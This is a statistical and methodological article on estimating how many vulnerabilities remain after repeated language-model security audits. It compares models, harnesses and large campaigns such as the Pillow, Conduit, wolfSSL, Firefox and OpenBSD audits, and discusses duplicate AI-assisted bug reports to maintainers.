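Predicting how many new findings the next pass will produce is easier than estimating how many bugs remain. Under the *Good-Turing estimate*, the expected number is about Q1/*m*. The first section showed that Q1/*m* is the average gain from the last pass, so using this estimate means assuming that the next pass will add as many new findings.

The next pass will produce slightly fewer new findings on average than the estimate predicts, because each pass leaves fewer to discover. The expected overestimate is at most 2Q2/(*m*(*m* − 1)), which is small after several passes.

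Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use another form of the estimate, dividing the number of bugs reported only once by the total number of reports to get the chance that the next report describes a new bug. They call the result an upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in almost half of the samples.

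Many flaws can remain even when the Good-Turing figure is low. If the next pass has a 0.001 probability of detecting each of 1,000 remaining flaws, it will find one on average and leave 999.

### The Pillow estimates

Wu and colleagues publish a Chao2 total of about 302 locations for their ten passes. With *S* = 243 and Q1 = 55, Q2 must be 23:

$$243+\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{55^2}{2\times 23}\approx 302.2$$

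A Q2 of 22 would give an estimated total of 305, and a Q2 of 24 would give 300. A Q2 of 23 also matches the reported figure that ten passes recover about 80.4% of the total.

The estimate implies that 59 more locations remained to be found. Chao's standard variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 273 to 361 for the total. That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats findings as independent, and the model's verdicts on Pillow changed in whole batches.

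An eleventh pass should find about 5.5 new locations by the Good-Turing rule, or between 5.0 and 5.5 after allowing for the overstatement. That is about 4% of the locations it would report.

The averaged curve also shows what an auditor would have estimated earlier. After three passes, the gains of 32 and 18 imply that about 54 locations were found in only one pass and about 42 in exactly two.

| Passes used | Distinct locations found | Estimated total | What further passes found |
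|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 | 176 | 184 after three |
| 3 | 184 | about 207 | 208 after five, 243 after ten |
| 10 | 243 | about 302 | no further passes |

The number of bugs found exceeded each early estimate within one or two more passes. The estimate of 302 uses more data, but it could be too low for the same reason.

### Do language-model passes meet the assumptions?

Keeping the code unchanged is the easiest condition to meet, since an auditor can freeze one version. The model should stay the same too, which is harder if the provider can replace it without notice.

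Correct merging matters more here than in most uses of the table, because Chao2 squares the number of one-off findings. If merging fails to match two passes' reports of the same flaw, Q2 falls by one and Q1 rises by two. With counts like those on Pillow, one such error raises the estimate by about eight. The five firmware passes with Mjolnir found 25 distinct issues, 16 of them seen once and five seen twice, so Chao2 gives about 45. If four of the 16 were really two flaws, each found by two passes, the estimate would fall to about 31. Żatuchin saw how much results can depend on this step when he had a model reclassify his candidate company names, which changed the set of names in half of the 4,500 answers.

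Passes are independent if each one starts in a fresh session without access to earlier results. Some sensible audit setups break this condition. If the harness gives the model a list of known findings and prompts it for others, the overlap drops to nearly zero and the estimate of remaining bugs rises sharply, however few are left.

Findings within one pass can also affect each other. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older models on files with several vulnerabilities and found that they tended to stop after a few. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in files with one, but only 39% in files with nine. The effect on the estimate depends on whether the model reports the same flaws each time. Suppose it reports three of nine flaws in each pass. If it picks them at random, two passes share one flaw on average, and that overlap gives the correct estimate of 3 × 3/1 = 9. If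 it picks the same three each time, the estimate is 3 × 3/3 = 3.

Flaws are plainly not all equally easy to detect, and even moderate differences matter. If the κ ≈ 6.8 reported in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* is the sum of a beta distribution's two parameters, a two-pass estimate would be about 11% too low for flaws with an average detection probability of 0.5. The paper's benchmark left out flaws that models always or never found, so the error in an ordinary audit should be larger.

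The last assumption, which no formula can check, is that every flaw has some chance of being found. The 16 known Pillow vulnerabilities that never reached the model had no chance of being found, so the estimate doesn't include them. The Microsoft post makes a similar point about whole classes of bugs, which nobody could have counted before someone thought to look for them.

### The estimate counts reports, true or false

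Wu and colleagues say that 302 is the number of locations their rules and model could report, not an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow. The figure includes false claims and leaves out flaws that the setup can't detect, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

False claims could make up a large part of the total. In their scans of 14 other programs, Wu and colleagues put 2,125 findings through a later check that tried to trigger them. The check rejected 1,099, just over half, as harmless or not exploitable, and another 382 never produced a signal at runtime. Nobody has run such a check on the Pillow findings.

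False findings can inflate the estimate of remaining bugs, especially if they tend to appear in only one pass. In the study of small JavaScript projects by Tal and colleagues, 80 of the findings that matched nothing on the scanner's list appeared in one pass and 24 in two. From these counts, Chao2 predicts about 107 more unmatched findings, counting each model configuration separately. Nobody checked how many of the unmatched findings were real, so most of the predicted 107 could be false.

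### Four ways to improve the estimate

An auditor can confirm the findings first and build the table only from those that hold up. If 20 of Pillow's 55 one-off locations turned out to be false and everything else was real, the estimate would drop from 302 to 247. But the auditor has to test one-off findings as thoroughly as the rest. If the auditor confirmed only recurring findings, Q1 would fall to zero and the formula would give zero missing flaws. The count also leaves out flaws that the auditor can't test. Wu and colleagues had 808 findings that they had not yet tried to run.

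Confirming the findings doesn't make estimates from small counts reliable either. Maintainers accepted every finding from the first three Mjolnir passes, which covered 16 distinct issues. Three issues appeared in every pass. If 11 of the other 13 appeared in one pass and two appeared in two, Chao2 estimates a total of about 36 issues. If all 13 appeared in only one pass, Q2 is zero and the substitute formula gives 68.

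**Allowing for unequal difficulty.** Grouping findings by difficulty, as Vander Wiel and Votta suggested, helps a little. If an auditor somehow knew after two passes which 56 Pillow locations would appear in all ten, and applied the two-sample formula only to the others, the estimate would rise from 176 to 188, still far below 243. Geer adds that each group must be large enough for some of its findings to appear more than once.

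There are more elaborate estimators, but they can disagree on the same data. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) lists twelve. On the Pillow counts, the first-order jackknife gives about 293 and the second-order version about 320. More passes would reduce the statistical error, but choosing an estimator would still mean guessing how many findings are very hard to detect, because populations of very different sizes can produce nearly the same ten columns.

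**Planting bugs.** If an auditor plants 20 bugs and the audit finds ten of them along with 30 real ones, the estimate is 60 real bugs, since the audit is assumed to find the same share of both. False reports about the planted bugs are easy to spot, and planted bugs can reveal flaws that the setup never finds. But the estimate depends on planted bugs being as hard to find as natural ones, and experience with Mills's method suggested that they are much easier. Results from the AI Cyber Challenge hint at this problem. Aggarwal and Singh report that the systems in the final found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. The same calculation would give only about 21 real vulnerabilities in all the code, which is hard to believe of large open-source projects.

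An auditor can scan an old version of a program and count how many of the vulnerabilities disclosed since then the audit finds. Ten passes over Pillow found four of 21 such vulnerabilities. The disclosures serve as a second sample, found by other people using other methods, so they can include flaws that the setup has no chance of finding. If 50 of the 243 reported locations were real vulnerabilities, for example, the two-sample formula would estimate a total of 50 × 21/4, or about 263.

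That figure would be very uncertain. With four hits in 21, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 42%. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with wolfSSL, an encryption library. They started with nine disclosed cases, decided that nine were too few to distinguish a detector that finds 40% from one that finds 55%, and collected 64 from the vendor's release notes. Disclosed vulnerabilities are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody found and chose to publish. Some of them may also have been in a model's training data.

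### Has anyone checked such an estimate?

No published study seems to have tested a capture-recapture estimate from language-model audits against a known number of flaws. The Pillow total may be the only such estimate published.

The study of WordPress plugins allows a small check, because there was a known flaw to find in each of its 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. For three of the models, the published counts are enough to work out how many combinations succeeded once, twice and three times:

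| Model | Combinations solved at least once | Chao2 estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 15.4 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 11 | 12.3 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The estimate was furthest off for Gemini, the most consistent model. Gemini had no one-off successes, so the formula gave an estimate of zero missing combinations, when half were actually missing. The 20 combinations involved only four flaws, so the size of the error may differ in other audits.

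A better test would follow the inspection study's design by running ten or more passes over code with many known flaws, computing the estimate from every subset of passes, and comparing each estimate with the known number of flaws. HoF-Bench already has four passes per model over 95 known vulnerabilities, so a first version of this test would not require paying for another audit.

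## What does a different model or harness find once one has run dry?

A different model usually finds vulnerabilities that the first one missed, but how many depends on how freely the models can search the code. In a study where 24 models explored the same files, the best one found about 60% of what all 24 found combined. When several models judged the same fixed list of suspicious places, ten passes with a small model covered nearly everything that three other models flagged.

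### Twenty-four configurations on one gateway

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 configurations on Conduit, the gateway whose duplicate reports they merged by root cause. Each configuration paired a different model with a program that ran it as an agent. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in the Claude Agent SDK, and most of the others in a minimal program called mini-SWE-agent. DeepSec's pattern matching selected about 150 files from one fixed version of Conduit, and every configuration investigated them twice with the same base prompt. The vulnerabilities weren't public at the time, so the models could not recall published reports. Together, the 48 runs found 265 confirmed security root causes.

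To compare a configuration's two runs, Galea Curmi and Wilde use the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of findings that both runs share divided by the number of distinct findings in the two together. It is 1 if the runs are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Across the 24 configurations, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. The last column of this table applies the two-sample estimate from the previous section to the published counts:

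| Configuration | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Union | Jaccard | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 0.51 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 0.62 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 0.46 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 0.83 | 23 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 0.35 | 22 |

Gemma, a small open model from Google, had the most repeatable runs and nearly the fewest findings. Its second run repeated all 19 findings from the first and added four, so the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining findings for Gemma. The other configurations found 242 more root causes in the same code.

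Two older Claude models used a different reasoning setting for the second run of their pair. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, reported 35 findings in the first run and 64 in the second. The second run included 31 of the original 35, so the runs differed mostly in the findings that the second one added.

### How far the GLM-5.3 estimate fell short

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, found the most root causes of any configuration, with 160 of the 265 (60.4%) across its two runs. The two-sample estimate of its total is 127 × 115/82, or about 178, the highest for any of the 24 configurations. GLM-5.3 therefore seemed to have about 18 root causes left to find, but the other models had found 105 that it had not.

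GLM-5.3 might still have found some of the 105 with more passes. The two-sample formula also fell short on the Pillow image library, where it estimated 176 locations from two passes, but ten passes found 243. If GLM-5.3's union grew in the same proportion between two passes and ten, it would reach about 234, probably including some of the 105. Nobody ran GLM-5.3 ten times on Conduit, so the study can't show which flaws needed another model and which needed only another pass.

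The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the model or the agent program caused the differences, because both changed together in many of the configurations. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn against attributing the differences to the models alone.

### How soon does adding models stop helping?

The models' findings overlapped a great deal, though no model found everything. Of the 265 root causes, 38 (14.3%) were found by only one model, and the average root cause was found by about eight. The overlap was smaller for ordinary defects, where 181 of 511 were found by only one model.

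The accumulation curve can be applied to models as well as passes. If each configuration's two runs count as one sample, the last of the 24 configurations adds an average of 38/24, or about 1.6, root causes, while an average configuration alone found about 93. So the first few models add a lot, but a 25th of a similar kind would probably add only one or two. A much stronger model could add more.

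Changing the prompt also helped in some cases. In a companion experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four of the models either a minimal prompt or extra information about the code, such as a map of which functions call which. Gemma had seemed to have nothing left to find, but with a map built by the analysis tool CodeQL it found 26 root causes in one run and 25 in another. Its two ordinary runs had found 23 between them, so each new run must have found at least two that both ordinary runs had missed.

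The same map had the opposite effect on GLM-5.1, an older Z.AI model. Its average fell from 71.5 with the ordinary prompt to 42 with the map, although the two runs with the map differed widely (29 and 55).

The companion experiment took 56 extra runs. The study confirmed 65 findings that no main run had kept, but 27 of these came from reports that the models had rejected. The extra runs therefore added at most 38 security flaws and ordinary defects, compared with 776 from the main runs. This is a small number, but the four models had already taken part in the main study, and there was less left to find by then.

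### Other models on a fixed list

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the model. After their ten passes over Pillow with gpt-5-mini, they gave the same 8,115 candidates to six other models, one pass each. GPT-5.5 flagged 127 locations, GPT-5.6 Luna 125 and GPT-5.6 Sol 121, close to the average of 134 for gpt-5-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 36, a small Qwen model 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight.

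A single gpt-5-mini pass covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 flagged, 78% of what Sol flagged and 72% of what Luna flagged. One gpt-5-mini pass covers about as much of another, so changing the model made roughly as much difference as rerunning gpt-5-mini. The ten gpt-5-mini passes together covered 97–99% of what each of the three other models flagged, and each of those models added at most four new findings. The 243 locations gpt-5-mini flagged were a small part of the list, so its high coverage did not come from flagging nearly everything.

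Wu and colleagues argue that several passes with a small model are better value for this kind of task than one pass with a large model. A gpt-5-mini pass cost about $161 and a GPT-5.5 pass about $900, so five small passes cost a little less than one large pass. The five small passes flag 208 locations on average, compared with 127 for the large pass. But reaching the 97–99% figure took ten small passes, or about $1,600.

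The three larger models added little to the list of suspected vulnerabilities, but the experiment doesn't show which model was best at recognising real ones. Nobody tested any of these locations at runtime, so a model that flags few locations could be more accurate than one that flags many.

### Why the two results can both hold

A likely explanation is that a fixed list removes one of the main ways in which models differ, though neither study tested this directly. To report a flaw, a model has to check the right code for the right kind of flaw, and then judge the code correctly. On Pillow, the harness gave every model the same list of places to check and a rule for each, so the models could differ only in their judgment, which also varied from one gpt-5-mini pass to the next.

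Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and repeated passes with one model examine 60 of them and eventually report all 60. If both models work from the same fixed list, a second model examines the same 60 and finds nothing new. If the second model instead chooses 60 independently of the first, an average of 36 will be the same flaws and 24 will be new.

Conduit was somewhere in between. Every model started from the same files, but each had much more choice than if it had started from a single location with a rule attached. It could choose which kinds of flaw to look for, which functions to follow and which other files to read.

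The choice of models may also explain part of the gap. gpt-5-mini and the three models whose findings it covered all come from OpenAI, so their judgments may be unusually similar, while the Conduit models come from about a dozen companies. A fairer test would give models from several companies the same fixed list, then let them search the same code freely, with enough passes of each to distinguish the effect of changing models from the effect of rerunning one.

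A fixed list also limits what any model can find. The list left out 16 known Pillow vulnerabilities, so no model could have found them.

### Several harnesses on wolfSSL

Wu and colleagues also compared harnesses on wolfSSL, the encryption library for which they had collected 64 later-disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs). They ran each system with its default settings on a version from before the fixes. A system got credit for a vulnerability if it reported a flaw in the same file and function as the fix.

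| Harness | Model | Found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 (52%) |
| BugStone-E2E, two models combined | gpt-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 | 35 (55%) |
| OpenAI's Codex security harness | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |
| All systems combined | | 43 (67%) |

The two models run in BugStone-E2E judged the same 6,099 candidates, and adding Kimi-K2.5 raised the total by two. The three other harnesses added eight more. That fits the explanation above, but those harnesses also used other models, and a repeat pass with BugStone-E2E might have found some of the eight.

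Anthropic's harness produced 15 findings and Visa's produced 3 with the same model, so knowing only which model a system uses does little to predict what it will find.

The ranking of the harnesses is less certain. BugStone-E2E reported more findings than any other system (103 with one model and 70 with the other, compared with 52 for Codex and at most 26 for the rest), which gave it more chances to name the right function. Naming the right function also doesn't prove that a system found the right flaw. Wu and colleagues' automatic matching agreed with 59 of 63 decisions made by hand, and two of the four errors credited another harness with a flaw it had not identified.

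The two-sample estimate can be checked again, this time with samples from different harnesses. All the systems together found 43 of the vulnerabilities, so BugStone-E2E's 35 and Codex's 22 must have had at least 14 in common. The estimate is then at most 35 × 22/14 = 55, below the known total of 64. Different systems may produce less similar samples, but some flaws were still hard for all of them.

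No system found the other 21. Four are in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse. Another is the reuse of a value that should change each time the library encrypts a message. Recognising it requires tracking several encryptions in a row, but BugStone-E2E's rules look for a dangerous operation at one place in the code. Wu and colleagues do not explain most of the remaining misses.

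### Three harnesses with the same model

In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) benchmarked three harnesses with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 24 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Their own system, Code-Augur, combines an agent with a fuzzer. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, relies mainly on fuzzing with help from language models. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent.

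Code-Augur found 8 of the 24 known vulnerabilities, Atlantis 9 and Claude Code 10. Adding up the best result on each project version gives 13, so the three systems together found at least that many. The other two harnesses, running the same model, therefore found at least three vulnerabilities that Claude Code missed. Atlantis could not run on two of the projects, which may have lowered the total.

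This comparison is small, and the Sonnet results come from single runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. But the three harnesses work in very different ways. Only Atlantis found the known vulnerabilities in assimp, a model-importing library, and libhevc, a video decoder. Claude Code did better than Code-Augur on libical, a calendar library.

### Passes that know what earlier passes found

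Every pass in the comparisons so far ran without access to the other passes' findings. An auditor can instead give a new pass the earlier findings, or use them to decide where to look next, which should save a lot of repetition. On Pillow, an average tenth pass reported 134 locations, of which only five or six were new. A pass given the earlier findings could leave out the other 128 or so, and nobody would have to match them to earlier reports.

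Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that uses earlier results in several ways:

- The harness divides each codebase into a grid, with one cell for each combination of a code area and a type of attack. After the initial hunt, a "Gapfill" agent creates new tasks for cells that have had little testing. Cloudflare repeats this until the agent stops producing findings.
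- A "Feedback" agent reviews rejected reports, shallow searches and repeated misses, then rewrites the instructions for tasks still in the queue.
- If a task ends with no findings, the harness marks it as shallow and runs it again.
- Each bug has an identifier that stays the same between runs, so a repeat discovery reopens the old record instead of creating a new one.

The identifiers reduce duplicate records after the model has finished searching, so they don't affect what it looks for. The other methods change the search itself, which may direct the model to neglected code but can also lead it away from code worth checking again.

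The Pillow data show how that might happen. When a pass missed a location that another pass flagged, the model had nearly always examined it and judged it harmless. A coverage map would mark that location as done, so a search for gaps would skip it, whereas an ordinary rerun lets the model judge it again. Cloudflare's reruns of empty tasks should recover some of these misses, but they don't include tasks that reported one flaw and overlooked another.

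A list of known findings can also lead a model to dismiss similar flaws as duplicates. In the invented library website, a model told about the loan flaw might treat the missing permission check on the export page as the same problem, even though the export page needs its own fix.

Notes on what seemed safe carry a greater risk. If the first Pillow pass had recorded all its "harmless" verdicts and the next nine passes had accepted them, the ten passes together would have found about 134 locations instead of 243. Their results would still have looked consistent, because each pass would have repeated the first one's mistakes.

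Cloudflare reports that each Gapfill pass costs roughly half as much as the initial hunt. But it doesn't compare these passes with the same number of uninformed ones, so the lower cost doesn't show that they find more bugs for the money. If an uninformed pass costs as much as the initial hunt, a Gapfill pass would need to find about half as many new bugs to be equally good value. Cloudflare says its reruns continue to find new bugs, but it doesn't say how many the system misses.

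It also changes models regularly, because different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code. This could offset some of the narrowing, since a new model may recheck a verdict that the old one would repeat. But if the new model gets the old one's notes, it could also repeat the old one's mistakes.

### Recording why code seemed safe

Luo and colleagues propose a way to keep an agent's conclusions and test them. When their agent, Code-Augur, decides that a piece of code is safe, it has to write the assumption behind that decision into the source code as an *assertion*, a condition the program can check as it runs. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break the assertion. If it finds one, the agent investigates whether the input reveals a real vulnerability or a mistaken assumption, then reports the vulnerability or corrects the assertion. Assertions that survive stay in the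 code for later audits.

Testing the agent's assertions with a fuzzer addresses the most common kind of miss on Pillow, where the model looked at the right place and wrongly judged it safe. A second model could read the same code and make the same error, but a fuzzer checks the assumption by running the program. In two benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur found 117 bugs, 45 of them because the fuzzer broke one of the agent's assertions.

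Code-Augur also found more bugs in total than Claude Code with the same model, by 59 to 44 on one benchmark and 58 to 36 on the other. Nearly all of this advantage came from bugs not already listed in the benchmarks. On the listed bugs, the two systems were about equal: Code-Augur found 33 of 39 on the first benchmark and 8 of 24 on the second, while Claude Code found 32 and 10. The average audit cost about $45 with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code, so spending the extra money on more Claude Code passes might have achieved some of the same gain.

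These results measure how much assertions help within one audit. For later audits, Luo and colleagues describe a case study of gpsd, a program that processes data from satellite receivers. Code-Augur recorded the assumption that the number of visible satellites would never exceed the number of channels the program allowed for. More than ten parts of the program set the satellite count from incoming data, and more than ten others relied on it.

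The developers' first repair limited the number in one of the places that used it. About four days later they added limits in about ten of the places that set it, and related repairs continued for four months. Luo and colleagues argue that the single assertion would have shown that the first repair was incomplete and would have linked the later bugs to the same cause. They based this on a review of the project's history, which doesn't measure how many extra bugs a second audit would find with the assertions in place.

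The case also shows why later audits should keep testing old assumptions, such as the program's channel limit. The developers raised it from 184 to 230 after one legitimate type of receiver turned out to need more channels.

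## What have large audit campaigns reported?

Companies that run large audits of real software mostly publish totals, such as the number of bugs they fixed or the price of the model's runs. They don't seem to have published how many new findings each pass added in any of the four campaigns below, so outsiders can't draw accumulation curves. The accounts show that heavily examined code still contains many flaws.

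*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of bug-hunting at Anthropic with what was then its newest model. The targets included OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and FFmpeg, a video-processing library. Mozilla has audited its Firefox browser with Anthropic's models since February 2026 (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried a system codenamed MDASH on six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Teleport, which makes access-control software for computer systems, had 13 engineers spend a quarter looking for vulnerabilities with language models (Picard, 2026, *We Had 13 Engineers Spend Three Months Finding Vulnerabilities with LLMs*).

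| Target | Runs or duration | Raw reports | Merged findings | Confirmed findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | about 1,000 runs | not disclosed | several dozen | not disclosed | under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg | several hundred runs | not disclosed | not disclosed | three fixed by April | about $10,000 |
| Firefox, first audit | unclear | unclear | 112 | 112, of which 22 were security-sensitive | unclear |
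| Firefox 150 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 271 | 271 fixed | not disclosed |
| Six projects (MDASH) | unclear | thousands | unclear | 99 checked by hand, 55 of them fixed | unclear |
| Teleport | three months | not disclosed | not disclosed | dozens fixed | not disclosed |

### How many passes is a thousand runs?

The OpenBSD campaign had the largest published number of runs. Mythos Preview first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. The harness then started separate agents on different files, beginning with the highest-rated. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs, and reported either a bug, with a proof of concept, or no bug. Another agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

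About a thousand of these runs found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the campaign produced one finding for every 17 to 28 runs, and each finding cost at most about $330 to $560. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

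They call the old flaw the most critical one they found in OpenBSD, but don't say how many of the other findings proved valid. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* estimates that finding a vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, $20,000 would pay for finding about seven. The estimate isn't specific to OpenBSD, but it suggests that many of the several dozen findings may have been minor.

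Each agent concentrated on one file, so the campaign's thousand runs could have covered 1,000 files once or 100 files ten times. It is unclear from the published account which it did. If it covered each file only once, it provides no evidence of what a second pass would add.

Carlini and colleagues assigned different files to different runs, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. This saves money but removes most of the overlap needed to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. Because the files were ranked, later runs examined less promising ones. They would probably have found less even if earlier runs had missed many bugs in the most promising files, so a falling yield would be weak evidence of saturation.

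Mozilla also gives each job a specific file to search. Teleport tried a harness called Conclave, which split the code into components and asked several agents, running different models, for the single most critical issue in each component. A component with ten serious flaws could then yield only a few per pass, and later passes might return the same few, which would look like saturation even though the instructions had caused it.

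### From raw reports to fixes

The MDASH pilot began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 reports to maintainers. Microsoft had introduced the system in May in *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Several of its developers came from the team that built Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge. InfoQ (2026) explains that MDASH uses separate agents for scanning, debate, validation, deduplication and exploitation.

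According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the pilot's six projects, which included the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking framework Netty. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked findings by hand and worked out fixes, taking about two days per project. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached official releases.

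"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so no more than about 5% of the raw findings became reports. The rest weren't necessarily false, since they included duplicates and perhaps real flaws too minor to report. Each project had at least 330 raw findings on average, too many to check carefully by hand in two days, so most were probably filtered out before the manual check.

Why the findings dropped out matters for judging saturation. If 2,000 raw findings had been 200 flaws reported ten times each, the system would have been producing mostly duplicates and might have had little left to report. If they had been 100 real flaws and 1,900 different false claims, maintainers could have received the same number of reports while the system was still producing new claims at a high rate.

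Microsoft also tested MDASH on known vulnerabilities and, according to InfoQ, reports that it found 96% of them in one Windows component and 100% in another. Both shares are far higher than in Pillow, where ten passes found four of 21. But the results are hard to compare without the number of passes and false reports, and the model's training data may have included some of the old vulnerabilities.

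Teams report different amounts of noise from such systems. Mozilla's harness makes the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*, says the output contains "almost no false positives". At Teleport, Conclave's output overwhelmed the people reviewing it, even though several agents had already argued over each finding. Conclave also did no better than an engineer who pointed a model at one component with a simple prompt and followed up on the answers.

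The type of flaw may explain part of this difference. Many Firefox bugs are memory errors that show up when the test case runs, while some Teleport bugs probably involve wrong permissions, which cause no crash.

The Teleport team still fixed dozens of security bugs. In one quarter, it found almost twice as many high-severity vulnerabilities as the company had found in the previous two calendar years, or close to 16 times the earlier quarterly rate. Part of the increase must come from having 13 engineers on the task, and Picard doesn't say how much time the company spent searching before. The team also didn't find everything its models could help find. Around the same time, the security firm Calif used the same models in a simulated attack on Teleport and found one of the most interesting vulnerabilities of the period, which Picard attributes to Calif's expertise.

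### Why a total is not a yield curve

Two campaigns can report the same total while one has nearly finished and the other is still finding bugs at its original rate. In this invented example, both make 1,000 runs and find 40 distinct bugs:

| Runs | New bugs in campaign A | New bugs in campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 30 | 8 |
| 201–400 | 7 | 8 |
| 401–600 | 2 | 8 |
| 601–800 | 1 | 8 |
| 801–1,000 | 0 | 8 |

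Campaigns A and B could both be announced as "40 bugs in 1,000 runs", an average of one bug per 25 runs, but another 200 runs would probably find almost nothing in A and about eight bugs in B. For repeated passes of a fixed setup, a company could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the number of passes and the number of findings that appeared in only one pass, which together give the average gain from the last pass.

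A monthly total has the same problem if it combines several searches. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, including 271 that it had found with Mythos Preview and fixed in version 150. Outside researchers reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. It says it found roughly a third of these with Mythos and fixed them in other releases, a third with other models in the same harness, and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing.

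From this split, about 115 of the 423 bugs fixed didn't come from Mythos in Mozilla's harness. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives a 2025 average of 21.5 fixes a month, so those 115 alone are more than five times the average. The April total also depends on how fast Mozilla could repair bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. With fewer contributors, fixes for the same discoveries would have been spread over a longer period, with a lower monthly peak.

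### When strangers report the same bug

Maintainers of widely used projects now receive the same AI-assisted finding from people who have no contact with each other. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau says the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to about ten a week, but the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. Since the start of 2026, the list has received five to ten reports a day, and most are correct. It now also gets duplicates every day, which Tarreau says had never happened before.

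In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication". He blamed the duplication on different people using the same tools, as Help Net Security reports in *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He advised anyone who finds a bug with AI to assume somebody else has found it too. He argued that private lists make the duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's reports.

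Tarreau has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, according to the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen. He concludes that *embargoes*, the periods when reporters and developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else could publish the same flaw the next day. In April, Tarreau's *[PATCH 0/3] Documentation* proposed new kernel guidelines that explain which kinds of bugs don't need private handling and what an AI-assisted report must contain.

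Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, also attributes its duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), chart the time between reports and the share of reports that turn out to be vulnerabilities, both up to September 2026, but they don't chart duplicates. There doesn't seem to be a published duplicate rate for the kernel, HAProxy or curl, so the evidence is the maintainers' descriptions.

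### Why rediscovered bugs are a poor sample

Repeated rediscovery suggests that a bug is easy to find with common tools, but it is weak evidence of how many harder ones remain. If two people had independently run one Pillow pass each, about three quarters of each person's list would have appeared on the other's, yet eight more passes would have added dozens of locations. Both people would also have missed every vulnerability that the harness never showed to the model, so heavy duplication can mean that people are missing the same bugs.

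A project with a long backlog will also receive more duplicates than one that fixes the same bugs promptly, because people can keep reporting a flaw until a fix is public. If, after the first report, other people report a flaw once every ten days on average, maintainers can expect 0.2 duplicates when the fix takes two days and six when it takes 60.

Public reports also leave out most of what the searchers found. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. flyingpenguin (2026), a brief critical of Anthropic's claims, later listed 23,019 reported vulnerabilities and 75 published fixes, and stated that humans had checked 8% of the findings. On those figures, the published fixes covered about 0.3% of the reports, and nobody could say how many of the others were real.

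Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, and it concentrates on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so the reports that people check first are not a random sample either. Reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues note that if this rate held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have found thousands more high-severity vulnerabilities. But the rate could be lower for those findings, because reviewers received the most severe ones first.

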